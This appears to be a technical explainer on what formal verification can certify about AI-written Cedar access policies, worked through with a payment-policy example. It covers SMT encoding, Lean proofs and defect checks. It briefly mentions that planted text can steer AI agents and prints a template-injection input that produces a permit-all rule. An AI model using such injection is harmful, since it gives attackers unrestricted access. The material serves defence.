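# What formal verification of AI-written security policies can and cannot certify

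## Security policies, formal analysis and AI authors

An access control policy is a set of written rules about who may do what to which resource, such as which employees may issue payments, which programs may read a customer's file, or which refunds a customer-service bot may grant. Security engineers have long written these rules by hand, and language models now write them too, including rules that limit what other AI systems may do. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, done mostly by computer, to establish that something like a policy has an exactly stated property, for example that it never allows a payment at night. Much of the difficulty with AI-written policies is that such a proof cannot show whether the company wanted payments to stop at night.

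### Requests, rules and permit sets

Many applications keep their access checks inside their own program code, where it is easy to make mistakes. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small to-do-list program whose check has four nested conditions. A programmer could open everyone's lists by leaving out a single "not". The alternative is to keep the rules in a separate file, in a language made for the purpose, and have the application consult a program called a policy engine before it acts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, developed one such language, Cedar, and publishes it as open source.

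The application sends the engine a request that names a principal (the user or program that wants to act), an action, a resource to act on, and a context (facts about the circumstances, such as the time or the network address). The engine returns "allow" or "deny". The following Cedar rule, slightly shortened, governs payments in a finance department. It comes from *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026), a study of how well language models write Cedar.

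```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  principal.isFinanceManager
  && context.isBusinessHours
  && (resource.invoice.status == "approved"
      || context.onCorporateNetwork)
};
```

The opening word makes this a permit rule. The parentheses restrict it to requests with the action `issuePayment`, from any principal and on any resource. The `when` clause adds conditions, with `&&` for "and" and `||` for "or". The rule matches a request if the principal is a finance manager, the time is within business hours, and either the invoice is approved or the request comes from the corporate network.

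A forbid rule has the same form and the opposite effect:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
unless { context.isBusinessHours };
```

Cedar allows a request when at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. An empty policy therefore denies everything (default deny), and one matching forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. In the to-do-list program of Cutler and colleagues, one rule lets any user create a list and another forbids interns to do so. An intern's request to create a list matches both, so the engine denies it.

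The schema declares the kinds of user and resource that rules can refer to, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. For the payment rule, the schema has to declare that a person either is or is not a finance manager, that a payment points to an invoice, and that an invoice's status is text. A program called a validator then compares the policy with the schema and catches slips such as `jobbLevel` for `jobLevel`. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine ignores any rule that runs into an error during evaluation, so a forbid rule with such an error does not block the requests it was written to block.

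A policy's permit set is the set of all requests it allows. Policies with quite different wording can have the same permit set, and changing a few words in a policy can greatly change which requests it allows. Only the permit set matters for access control, and formal analysis is a way to reason about it without listing every request, since there may be infinitely many.

### Two versions of a payment policy

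The business rule behind the Cedar code above runs roughly like this: finance managers may issue payments only during business hours, and only against approved invoices unless the request comes from the corporate network. The permit rule already shown is one way to write it. Call it policy A:

> A = manager AND hours AND (approved OR network)

An author could also work through the sentence piece by piece, first the ordinary case and then the exception, each as a rule of its own. Zhou and colleagues print a version of this kind as a mistake that looks natural and is hard to spot. Call it policy B:

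```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  principal.isFinanceManager && context.isBusinessHours
  && resource.invoice.status == "approved"
};
// the network exception, as a separate rule
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { principal.isFinanceManager && context.onCorporateNetwork };
```

> B = (manager AND hours AND approved) OR (manager AND network)

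The condition about business hours has dropped out of the second rule. Both policies deny every payment request from someone who is not a finance manager, so they can differ only on requests from managers. Three yes-or-no facts then give eight combinations:

| Business hours | Invoice approved | Corporate network | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
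| yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny |
| no | yes | yes | **deny** | **allow** |
| no | yes | no | deny | deny |
| no | no | yes | **deny** | **allow** |
| no | no | no | deny | deny |

Policy A allows three of the eight cases and policy B allows five. They disagree on the two cases outside business hours on the corporate network. Under policy B, a manager at an office desk at midnight can pay an invoice that nobody has approved.

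Adding the forbid rule shown earlier repairs policy B. The rule removes every case outside business hours and leaves the other four rows unchanged, so the combined policy permits exactly what policy A permits, with three rules instead of one. Zhou and colleagues mean the network exception to lift only the approval requirement, but the sentence could also be read as lifting the limit on hours as well.

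### What a solver adds to testing

The usual way to check a policy is to try it. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes development teams that put questions such as "Can Alice view this document?" to their policies and compare the answers with what they expect. A careful tester of the payment policy might write one test for each phrase of the business rule:

- a manager, in business hours, with an approved invoice, off the network: allow
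- the same manager with an unapproved invoice: deny
- the same manager with an unapproved invoice, on the network: allow
- a manager at home in the evening with an approved invoice: deny
- a clerk, at any time: deny

Policies A and B both pass all five tests. The tests cover every condition in the rule but not the one combination of conditions for which the policies give different results.

The tester could run all eight cases when there were only three yes-or-no facts. Real requests contain user names, file paths, amounts of money and network addresses, and the number of combinations soon has no practical limit. AWS faced this problem years before language models wrote policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018), which describes AWS's policy analyser Zelkova, reports that some customers had tried to enumerate every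 possible request and found the task intractable. Others searched the text of their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that might open a resource to the public. Such a search can miss dangerous policies because it does not fully account for what the rules mean in combination.

Zelkova relied on an SMT solver, and so does Cedar's analysis. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula may speak of numbers, text, sets and the like. For policy analysis the request itself becomes the unknown. An analyst who wants to know whether policy B allows anything that policy A denies gives the solver the formula

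> B AND NOT A

and the solver looks for a request that satisfies it. The example is small enough to work by hand. During business hours both policies come down to the same condition, manager AND (approved OR network), so no request in business hours can satisfy the formula. Outside business hours policy A is always false, while policy B comes down to manager AND network. The formula is therefore true for a manager on the corporate network outside business hours, and for no other request. A solver would return one such request in full, with a named person and a named payment. This is a counterexample: a concrete request that shows a claimed property, here "policy B allows no more than policy A", to be false.

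The opposite formula, A AND NOT B, has no solution. The solver proves this by reasoning about the formula's structure instead of trying every value, much as one can prove that no even number greater than two is prime without checking each one. The result covers every request the schema can describe. Together, the two answers show that policy B permits every request policy A permits, and at least one that A does not.

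A solver also doesn't limit its search to likely values. For a variant of the payment policy that is too strict, Zhou and colleagues print a counterexample containing an invoice whose status is an empty string. The schema allows such an invoice, but few testers would think to try one.

For the example applications of Cutler and colleagues, translating a question about policies into a formula and solving it took 75.1 milliseconds on average. This speed depends on the policy language, Cedar, which has no general loops and whose designers left out features that would have made exact analysis impossible. There is no guarantee that an access check written in an ordinary programming language such as Python can be analyzed as quickly or exactly.

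### How AI comes to write policies

The most direct route starts from plain language. On 3 March 2026, AWS opened to all customers a service that converts rules written in ordinary English into Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules govern AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that act through tools, for instance by looking up an order or issuing a refund. A gateway stands between the agent and its tools, and each tool call becomes a request that the Cedar engine must allow. AWS puts the limits outside the agent because text planted by an attacker in an email or a tool's output can steer the agent's model.

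AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how one language model writes Cedar rules to limit an agent run by another. The model drafts the rules from an administrator's description of which tools the agent may call and under what conditions. A separate program builds a schema from the tools' own descriptions, and the validator checks the draft against it. Solver-based analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain conditions that no request can meet. Any errors found are used to correct the draft.

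Researchers have built many variants for agents' tools. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey systems that extract rules from an organisation's policy documents, derive them from the task a user has set, or predict them from the user's past preferences. They caution that the correctness of rules extracted from documents depends on whether the translation preserves the intended restriction. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes rules from the tools' specifications, from records of harmless tasks (which expose rules that are too strict) and from attacks that got through (which expose missing rules). The SMT solver Z3 checks each set of proposed rules, and if it finds a counterexample, the language model revises the set.

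Policies can also be derived from program code. An application that runs on AWS needs explicit permission for every operation it performs there, and AWS offers more than 20,000 distinct permissions across more than 400 services. Developers who already use an AI coding assistant can ask it to write the policy as well. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) observed three recurring faults in what the assistants produce: they omit permissions the application needs, add restrictions so narrow that legitimate requests fail, and invent condition names. All three lead to denied requests, which somebody notices when the application stops working, whereas excess permissions cause no such failure. Filieri and colleagues built a tool that reads the source code and derives a policy by fixed rules, without a language model. An assistant can call this tool instead of writing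 the policy itself.

Policy B is a difficult case for any of these arrangements because a search for internal faults would find nothing to send back to the model. The policy is valid Cedar, and it neither allows everything nor denies everything. Each of its two rules can match a request, and each allows something that the other does not.

### Engine, property, intent

Suppose that policy B is in force and the midnight payment goes out. An investigator would have three separate questions to answer.

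A policy engine can misapply its rules, for example by letting a permit rule override a forbid rule. For Cedar, there is strong evidence against faults of this kind. AWS reports proofs that Cedar's decision procedure denies requests by default, gives forbid rules precedence and does not depend on the order of the rules. In the midnight case, the engine applied the rules correctly, since policy B allows the payment.

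A solver can determine whether a policy has a stated property, covering every request at once. For example, it can show that policy A has the property "no payment outside business hours" and that policy B lacks it. Someone must first write the property in a form the solver can use.

That property may not be what the company wanted. If the company keeps a night shift at headquarters to pay urgent bills, policy B is the right policy, and policy A would block people from doing their work. The formulas, the table and every answer from the solver would be the same in either case. Only the people responsible for the finance department can say whether the company has such a shift.

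Cedar's documentation divides responsibility in the same way. Cedar's developers are responsible for ensuring that policies are evaluated correctly, and users are responsible for ensuring that their policies implement what they mean to authorise. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction in their experiment. They count a policy as correct when it passes a prepared set of solver checks, but they acknowledge that no solver can establish whether those checks are faithful to the original requirement. They relied on a language model and human reviewers, who read a sample, to assess that.

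## How a policy becomes a formula, and what is proved about the tools

A solver works on formulas, so Cedar's symbolic compiler first translates the policy into one. If the translation changes the policy's meaning, the solver will give a correct answer about the wrong policy. Cedar's developers have therefore put much of their effort into proving that the translation preserves its meaning.

### From rules to a formula

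The translation starts with single rules. As Cutler and colleagues define it, each rule becomes one condition, which joins the restrictions in the rule's parentheses to its `when` clause with "and". An `unless` clause goes in negated. A bare `principal` or `resource` restricts nothing and contributes only the word "true". Policy A, the single payment rule, becomes:

```
true && action == Action::"issuePayment" && true
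&& principal.isFinanceManager
&& context.isBusinessHours
&& (resource.invoice.status == "approved"
    || context.onCorporateNetwork)
```

The compiler then combines the rules in the same way as the engine. If the permit rules have the conditions P1, P2 and so on, and the forbid rules have the conditions F1, F2 and so on, the policy allows a request exactly when

> (P1 OR P2 OR ...) AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR ...)

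Policy A has one permit rule and no forbid rule, so P1 is the whole formula. The repaired policy B, with its two permit rules and the added forbid rule, gives

> ((manager AND hours AND approved) OR (manager AND network)) AND NOT (NOT hours)

The two negations cancel, so "hours" becomes a condition on both permit rules. The result is manager AND hours AND (approved OR network), which is the formula of policy A.

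A solver also needs to know what "manager" and "approved" refer to, and this information comes from the schema. The compiler builds a separate formula for each combination of action, kind of principal and kind of resource that the schema allows. For people issuing payments, a simplified version looks like this in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, which puts each operator before the things it applies to:

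```
; kinds of things, each identified by a text name
(declare-datatype Person  ((Person  (eid String))))
(declare-datatype Payment ((Payment (eid String))))
(declare-datatype Invoice ((Invoice (eid String))))

; the attributes that the schema declares
(declare-datatype PersonAttrs
  ((PersonAttrs (isFinanceManager Bool))))
(declare-datatype PaymentAttrs ((PaymentAttrs (invoice Invoice))))
(declare-datatype InvoiceAttrs ((InvoiceAttrs (status String))))
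(declare-datatype Context
  ((Context (isBusinessHours Bool) (onCorporateNetwork Bool))))

; the stored data, left open
(declare-fun Person.attrs  (Person)  PersonAttrs)
(declare-fun Payment.attrs (Payment) PaymentAttrs)
(declare-fun Invoice.attrs (Invoice) InvoiceAttrs)

; the request, left open
(declare-const principal Person)
(declare-const resource  Payment)
(declare-const context   Context)

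; policy A
(define-fun A () Bool
  (and (isFinanceManager (Person.attrs principal))
       (isBusinessHours context)
       (or (= (status (Invoice.attrs
                        (invoice (Payment.attrs resource))))
              "approved")
           (onCorporateNetwork context))))
```

The formula omits the test on the action because it covers only `issuePayment`. The three `declare-fun` lines represent the company's records. For example, `Invoice.attrs` maps each invoice to its attributes. The solver can vary these functions as well as the request, so its search covers every possible staff list and set of invoices.

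Two more lines ask whether policy A ever allows a payment outside business hours:

```
(assert A)
(assert (not (isBusinessHours context)))
```

The first line can hold only if `isBusinessHours` is true, and the second only if it is false. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", meaning no such request exists. If policy B's formula replaces policy A's, the solver finds values that work, such as a request from the corporate network outside business hours, together with a table that makes every person a finance manager.

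The translation must also reproduce what happens when a rule causes an error. In Zhou and colleagues' scenario, invoices record an amount and a surcharge. If someone added a rule forbidding payments when the two together exceed 10,000, Cedar would have to add them. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, and a sum too large to fit causes an error. The engine would then ignore the new rule, and the payment could go through. A translation that used unlimited whole numbers would miss this case. Cedar's compiler uses 64-bit numbers and gives each condition three possible outcomes (true, false and error), and only "true" counts as a match.

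### False assurance and false alarms

An analysis is sound if every property it confirms holds for all requests; otherwise it can give false assurance. It is complete if, for every violation it reports, at least one possible request breaks the property; otherwise it can raise false alarms. AWS states that Cedar's analysis is both sound and complete. Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that reported a violation for every policy would be sound and one that approved every policy would be complete. Practical use also requires decidability, meaning that some method always reaches an answer.

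Researchers had been comparing access policies by logical methods since at least 2005, but Zelkova brought the approach to a large cloud service. AWS customers control access to their storage and computing with policies written in an older and simpler language than Cedar, made up of "allow" and "deny" statements. Backes and colleagues translate such a policy into the same kind of formula, which is true when some allow statement applies and no deny statement does. In their example, one policy gives everybody access to a course folder, except that students cannot read the exam answers. Anyone who is not a student can therefore read the answers, including people with no connection to the course.

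In 2018 AWS services called Zelkova many millions of times a day. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) puts the figure at a billion. Backes and colleagues report that 99% of questions took less than 160 milliseconds. Answering these questions is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from wildcards in text, such as `cs240/*`, which matches everything in a folder.

Wildcards are also easy to translate wrongly. Translating the pattern `ab*bc` as "starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`" would wrongly include `abc`, by counting its single `b` twice. Zelkova's translation explicitly excludes `abc`. Without that exclusion, an analyst looking for excess access would get false alarms from an allow statement, because it would appear to grant access that does not exist. A deny statement would make the policy look stricter than it is, so the solver could miss a real leak.

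According to Torlak, Zelkova is sound but not complete. Its customers can rely on a property it confirms, but a violation it reports may be impossible.

### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar's designers wanted both guarantees and restricted the language to get them. It has no general loops or side effects, so evaluating a rule changes nothing outside it. In the version that Cutler and colleagues describe, a rule can compare, add and subtract whole numbers, but can multiply them only by a constant. It can also compare text or match it against wildcard patterns. The validator works out the type of every expression in advance, and each Cedar type corresponds directly to a type that solvers support.

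Groups caused another problem. A Cedar rule can test whether a user belongs to a team, directly or through other teams, and Cedar requires that no team belong to itself through such a chain. A solver doesn't enforce this requirement unless it is part of the formula. Without it, the solver would treat the condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A", an example from Cutler and colleagues that no real data can meet, as possible and report a false alarm. Adding the statement "for all teams, no team contains itself" would rule out the circle, but statements about all teams make the problem undecidable, and the solver may then run out of time or answer "unknown". Evaluating any one policy involves only finitely many users, teams and resources, which Cedar's designers call its footprint. The compiler therefore adds the no-circles requirement only for members of the footprint.

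These restrictions limit the policies Cedar can express. Cedar decides each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues excluded from their dataset any requirement that depends on unrecorded history or on system-wide totals. For Cedar to enforce a limit of three payments a day, for example, the application would have to keep the count and supply it with each request.

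More expressive languages avoid some of these drawbacks but are harder to analyse. Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, lets policy authors search through data and define what "allow" and "deny" mean. It builds on Datalog, a logic-based query language, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues therefore expect an analyser for Rego to be difficult to build. Exact analysis of simple Rego policies may still be possible, but a tool for the whole language would sometimes have to give up or approximate.

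CEL, Google's Common Expression Language, is closer to Cedar in that it has no general loops and every expression terminates. But CEL expressions can test every element of a list, match regular expressions and call functions that the application supplies. An exact analysis would need a formula for each of those functions.

XACML, an older XML-based standard, has had analysers for years. Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, describe one analyser as sound for a limited part of the language. They describe another, which covers a different part, as neither sound nor complete. They concede that parts of their comparison are subjective.

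### A second Cedar, written for proofs

The formulas describe how the engine should decide, but the running engine could still have bugs. Cedar's developers address this by writing the core of the language twice, once in Rust for the production engine and once as a short model in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean lets people write mathematical proofs about programs and checks every step. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) count 1,673 lines for the model and 5,714 for the proofs, against 15,693 lines of production Rust, in *How We Built Cedar*.

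The proofs cover the basic decision rules, such as default deny, and some less obvious properties. To save time, the engine evaluates only the rules that could apply to a request's principal and resource, and one theorem shows that this never changes the decision. Another shows that a policy accepted by the validator cannot cause a type error, such as adding a number to a date. That proof took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. Readers have to trust Lean's small proof-checking core, but they do not have to check the individual steps.

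All of these theorems are about the Lean model. The developers decided against running the Lean code itself in production because few programmers know Lean and the C code that Lean generates is hard to debug. Instead, they use random testing to check whether the production code behaves like the model. Each test runs for six hours every day, while a program generates policies, data and requests, usually millions of them, and feeds them to both versions. If the results differ, one of the two has a bug. AWS does not release a new version of Cedar unless the model, the proofs and these tests are up to date.

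Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs in the validator while working on the model and its proofs, and another 21 by random testing of the components. In one case, the Rust code accepted network addresses with numbers in octal notation, but the model did not. In another, they disagreed about the length of a text, which can mean its number of bytes, characters or visible symbols. The developers removed the length function from the language before release.

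Random testing is a limited substitute for proof. At one stage, more than a third of the conditions from the main generator were just "true" or "false", which tested very little, so the developers had to write a better generator. The tests also missed a mistake in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that decides group membership, because they never produced an input that triggered it. A mistake in that operator could change who gets access. The developers have fixed this one, but similar mistakes could remain in production code that random inputs rarely reach.

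### Proofs about the analysis

When Cutler and colleagues published Cedar's design in 2024, they had proved the translation of policies into formulas correct only by hand. SymCert, a framework Torlak built at AWS, moves the proof into Lean and extends it to the full language and the other parts of an analysis.

One of those parts turns the solver's answer back into a counterexample that a person can use. The solver assigns attributes and groups to every possible user and resource, of which there are infinitely many, but it applies the no-circles requirement only inside the footprint. In Torlak's online school example, the solver's answer included a course category that was a member of itself. SymCert keeps the solver's choices for the footprint, removes all group memberships outside it, and extracts a finite set of data that the Cedar engine could process. Torlak proves that the policies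 give the same results after this repair.

The proofs guard against compiler mistakes that would make the formula no longer match the policy, such as mishandling an error inside a condition or simplifying a formula too aggressively. Torlak reports that both caused subtle bugs during development and that the proofs exposed them. SymCert also has theorems against two mistakes in the requirements on groups. Requirements that are too strict could exclude a real counterexample and make the analysis unsound, while requirements that are too loose would let through impossible counterexamples.

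The final theorems are about complete analyses. They guarantee that if an analysis finds that a policy denies everything, the engine's model denies every well-formed request that the schema allows, and that if it returns a counterexample, the model allows that request. Torlak proved corresponding guarantees for four other questions: whether a policy allows everything, whether one policy allows everything that another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies have no allowed request in common.

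SymCert's code is 2,239 lines long and took 158 hours, while its proofs are 21,747 lines long and took 505 hours. An earlier attempt in another proof language, Dafny, had produced about 8,000 lines of fragile proof for only part of Cedar. Once the framework existed, additions took much less work. Writing the five analyses and proving them correct took one working day. When Cedar gained dates and times, a developer new to Lean updated SymCert and its proofs in eight days.

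Torlak also used a demonstration tool to measure speed on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. The median time to build a formula was under 20 milliseconds in every application, and the median time to solve it was under 40. The largest example, with 15 policies, needed 448 queries and took seven seconds in total on a quad-core Intel i5 processor. These examples are small and tidy, so a company with thousands of rules may see quite different times.

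### What users still have to trust

SymCert's main theorems begin with the condition "If the solver is correct". The solver is itself a large program, and SymCert proves nothing about it. A bug that made the solver return "unsatisfiable" too early would give false assurance about a policy.

AWS's production analysis service is also a translation, with SymCert and the analyses rewritten from Lean into Rust. Its developers compare the Rust version with the Lean original every day by random testing. The theorems apply only to the original, so the evidence for the production service, like the evidence for the engine, is strong but falls short of proof.

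Users are responsible for making sure the schema describes their data correctly. The theorems cover only requests and data that fit the schema, and policies that are equivalent under it can behave differently on other requests and data, as policy A and the repaired policy B can. The schema requires every request to include whether it falls within business hours. Suppose a bug in the application omits this information, and nothing checks the request against the schema before the engine decides.

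Under policy A, a finance manager's request now causes an error in the only rule, so the engine ignores that rule and denies the payment. Under the repaired policy B, the request causes the same error in the forbid rule, which the engine also ignores. The permit rule for the corporate network has no condition on business hours, so it still matches, and the engine allows the payment at any time of day. The proof that the two policies are equivalent remains correct, but it does not cover this request.

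"Formally verified Cedar" thus fairly describes the engine's model, the validator's model and the SymCert analyses. It does not describe the policies people write in Cedar, and Cedar's documentation leaves their correctness to users. Even in the developers' own examples, Torlak's tool found likely authoring mistakes in three of the eight applications. All of these mistakes were rules that other rules had made redundant.

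A more dangerous case appears in the security guide in Cedar's documentation. An application builds a rule by pasting a user's input into a template that ends with the condition `principal.level > 3`. An attacker types `principal,action,resource); //` where the application expects a name. The two slashes turn the rest of the line into a comment, condition included, and the result is

```
permit (principal,action,resource);
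```

A Cedar policy can be valid and still let anyone do anything. The engine would enforce such a policy correctly, and every theorem about Cedar would still hold.

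## Checks that need only the policy

A rule that no request can match is almost certainly a mistake, whatever its author wanted. Generic checks for such mistakes need only the policy and its schema, so a company can run them on AI-written rules without first writing down what the rules should achieve. AWS built four of them into Cedar Analysis, an open-source command-line tool meant partly as a demonstration. A programming library from Cedar (2025) also checks for runtime errors.

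### A formula for each defect

As before, P1, P2 and so on are the conditions of the permit rules, and F1, F2 and so on are the conditions of the forbid rules. Each mistake below adds one rule to policy A, which has a single permit rule with condition P1.

An author who wants managers to be able to pay "approved and scheduled invoices" might turn the phrase into code word for word:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
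when {
  principal.isFinanceManager
  && resource.invoice.status == "approved"
  && resource.invoice.status == "scheduled"
};
```

An invoice has only one status, so no request can meet these conditions and the rule is vacuous. To detect this, an analyst gives the solver the rule's own condition:

> P2

If a solver returns "unsatisfiable" for a rule's conditions, that proves they can never all be true. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, and notes that people and AI systems both make this mistake.

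The formula for a vacuous forbid rule is F1 alone. This defect is more dangerous than a permit rule that never takes effect, because managers will complain if they cannot pay a scheduled invoice, but nobody complains about a prohibition that never applies.

The check can miss a rule that never applies in practice, because the solver can use any value the schema allows. Suppose the author had misspelt a status as "aproved". No real invoice would match, but the schema declares the status only as text, so the solver can construct an invoice with the misspelt status and the rule passes.

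A forbid rule can also cancel a permit rule that is fine by itself. The rule that repaired policy B forbids payments *unless* the time is within business hours. With `when` in place of `unless`, it becomes:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.isBusinessHours };
```

The solver now looks for a request that the permit rule matches and no forbid rule blocks:

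> P1 AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR ...)

Here the formula is manager AND hours AND (approved OR network) AND NOT hours, which has no solution. The permit rule still matches requests, but the forbid rule blocks all of them.

Policy A has no other permit rule, so the mistaken forbid rule makes the whole policy deny every payment. The formula for a policy that allows nothing is the policy itself:

> (P1 OR P2 OR ...) AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR ...)

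A policy can pass this check and still contain a cancelled rule. If another permit rule let managers pay urgent bills at night, the policy would allow those payments even though policy A's original rule had no effect.

The opposite defect is a policy that allows everything. Here the author wanted to exclude disputed and cancelled invoices:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
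when {
  resource.invoice.status != "disputed"
  || resource.invoice.status != "cancelled"
};
```

The condition needed `&&`. Every possible status differs from at least one of the two words, so the condition is always true, and any clerk can pay any invoice at any hour. The solver searches for a request that the policy denies:

> NOT ((P1 OR P2 OR ...) AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR ...))

It would need an invoice that is both "disputed" and "cancelled", and none exists. AWS gives a similar example, a discount rule that applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. Cedar's compiler builds a separate formula for each action, so "everything" here means every payment request, not every action in the finance system.

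A shadowed rule can match requests but changes no decision. The following rule is harmless, and policy A does not need it:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  principal.isFinanceManager && context.isBusinessHours
  && resource.invoice.status == "approved"
};
```

A permit rule makes a difference only if it allows a request that no other permit rule matches and no forbid rule blocks. A forbid rule makes a difference only if it blocks a request that would otherwise get through. The formulas for P2 and F1 are:

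> P2 AND NOT (the other permit conditions) AND NOT (the forbid conditions)

> (P1 OR P2 OR ...) AND F1 AND NOT (the other forbid conditions)

The formula for the new permit rule has no solution, because policy A's own rule already covers approved invoices.

As AWS describes it, Cedar Analysis reports a permit rule as shadowed when one other permit rule already allows all its requests. Comparing rules in pairs can miss a rule that several others cover only in combination. Suppose one rule lets managers pay approved invoices in business hours, a second lets them pay any invoice from the corporate network in business hours, and a third allows both kinds of payment for invoices under 1,000. The first two rules together cover the third, though neither does alone. The formula above detects such a rule because it excludes all other permit rules at once.

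The joint formula also needs fewer queries. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, one policy engine in AgentCore, the AWS service for controlling agents' tool calls, can hold 1,000 rules. If all of them permitted the same action, comparing every ordered pair would take 999,000 queries. The joint formula would take only 1,000, though each would be larger.

For runtime errors, the defect shows up as a solution. Take the earlier rule against payments above 10,000, which the engine ignores when the sum is too large to store:

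```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  resource.invoice.amount + resource.invoice.surcharge > 10000
};
```

The analyst gives the solver the formula "evaluating this rule causes an error". A solution might be an invoice for 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest number Cedar can store, with a surcharge of 1, because adding the two causes an overflow.

An obvious repair is to test the amount and the surcharge separately before adding them:

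```
when {
  resource.invoice.amount > 10000
  || resource.invoice.surcharge > 10000
  || resource.invoice.amount + resource.invoice.surcharge > 10000
}
```

Cedar stops evaluating an "or" as soon as one part is true, so it never adds very large amounts. The solver would then return two very large negative numbers, whose sum also overflows. The schema allows them, and a reviewer could easily overlook the case.

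Programmers can build most of these checks from a few ready-made ones in the Cedar library, such as whether a policy always denies or always allows. A permit rule is vacuous if a policy containing only that rule always denies. A forbid rule has to be tested together with a rule that permits everything, because a policy with only forbid rules always denies. If the combined policy always allows, the forbid rule is vacuous.

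### Policies A and B pass

The generic checks give the same results for policy A and for policy B, whose network exception mistakenly lifts the limit on hours as well:

| Question | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Can every rule match a request? | yes | yes |
| Does every rule change some decision? | yes | yes |
| Does the policy deny any payment? | yes, any clerk's | yes, any clerk's |
| Does the policy allow any payment? | yes, a manager's, in business hours, for an approved invoice | yes, the same one |
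| Can any rule cause a runtime error? | no | no |

Neither policy has a forbid rule, so no permit rule can be cancelled.

Policy B's network rule passes the shadowing check because the solver can find a request that the network rule matches and the rule for approved invoices does not. Three kinds of request qualify, all from managers on the corporate network: an unapproved invoice during business hours, an approved invoice outside business hours, and an unapproved invoice outside business hours. Two of the three are payments that policy B should have denied. The solver may well return the midnight payment as evidence that the network rule has an effect.

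The repaired policy B also passes every check. Each of its permit rules still allows something that no other rule does, and its forbid rule blocks the payments outside business hours.

### Rules that apply in order

Firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, usually work through a numbered list and apply the first rule that matches. Whether a rule has any effect then depends on the rules above it. If R1, R2 and so on are the conditions of the rules in order, rule 5 never takes effect when this formula has no solution:

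> R5 AND NOT (R1 OR R2 OR R3 OR R4)

Suppose line 1 of a first-match list allows all payments by finance managers, and line 2 denies their payments outside business hours. Line 1 decides every request that line 2 matches, so line 2 never takes effect. In Cedar, the same two rules would work in either order.

Defects of this kind were a research subject long before language models wrote policies. Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004), in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, set out to identify every anomaly that firewall rules can contain. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, describe five kinds within a single firewall:

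| Anomaly | Situation | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | An earlier rule with the opposite action matches everything this rule matches | critical error |
| Correlation | Two rules with opposite actions each match part of what the other matches | warning |
| Generalization | A later rule with the opposite action matches everything an earlier rule matches, and more | warning |
| Redundancy | Another rule already takes the same action on the same traffic | error |
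| Irrelevance | No traffic that passes through the firewall can match the rule | anomaly |

Generalization gets only a warning because a narrow rule followed by a broad one is a common way to write an exception. Al-Shaer and colleagues count redundancy as an error because extra rules slow the filtering, though they concede that administrators sometimes prefer to keep them. To detect irrelevance, their tool needs a map of the network as well as the rules.

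They also found that problems can arise between firewalls that have no anomalies of their own. For example, a firewall nearer the source can block traffic that one further along is meant to accept.

The payment policy can also be a first-match list:

1. Allow finance managers on the corporate network.
2. Deny everyone outside business hours.
3. Allow finance managers if the invoice is approved.

With a default of "deny", this list permits exactly what policy B permits. If lines 1 and 2 are swapped, it permits exactly what policy A permits. No line is dead in either version, but lines 1 and 2 are correlated, since both match a manager on the corporate network at midnight and take opposite actions. A warning about this correlation would direct an administrator to the right lines, but it would appear in both versions because correlation does not depend on the order. An analyser looking for such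 conflicts in the Cedar version of policy B would find none, because policy B contains no forbid rule.

### Reading a finding

A forbid rule is often worth keeping even if an analyser reports it as redundant, because it may block requests that a later permit rule would allow. Suppose somebody adds the correct business-hours forbid rule to policy A. The rule is shadowed, because it blocks nothing that policy A would have allowed. But if a colleague or a language model later adds the network exception as a separate permit rule, as in policy B, only the forbid rule will prevent payments at midnight. The shadowing check that AWS lists for Cedar Analysis covers only permit rules, so it would not report this forbid rule.

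A finding about one rule can also result from a fault in another. Adding the mistaken rule about disputed and cancelled invoices to policy A makes the original rule redundant, because the new rule already allows every payment. The analyser would then report the original rule as shadowed, although it is the correct one. If it were deleted, the policy would still allow every payment.

Redundancy findings also depend on each other. If a policy contains the same permit rule twice, each copy is redundant because of the other. An administrator can delete either one, but must then rerun the check before deleting anything else.

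Cedar Analysis reports a conflict between permit and forbid rules only when the forbid rules block everything that a permit rule allows. Partial overlaps can be intentional, as in the repaired policy B, where the forbid rule blocks a midnight payment that the network rule permits. A tool that reported every such overlap would warn about the repaired policy but not the faulty one.

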